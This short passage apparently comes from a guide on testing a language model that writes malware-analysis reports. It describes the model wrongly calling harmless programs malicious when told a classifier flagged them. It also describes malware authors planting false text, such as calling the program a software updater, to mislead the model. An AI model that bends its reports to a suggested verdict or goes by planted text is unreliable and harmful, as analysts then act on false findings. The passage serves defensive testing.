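The model that writes the report also needs testing. One test is to give it harmless programs and tell it that a classifier has flagged them. If it describes 30 of 100 as malicious, but only five when given the same programs without a verdict, the verdict is leading it to report malicious behaviour that isn't there. Giving it randomly chosen highlights can reveal the same problem. A malware author can also mislead the model by placing false text in the file, such as a description of the program as a software updater. The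 analyst should therefore check the important claims against the program's instructions and observed behaviour, not against names or messages in the file.
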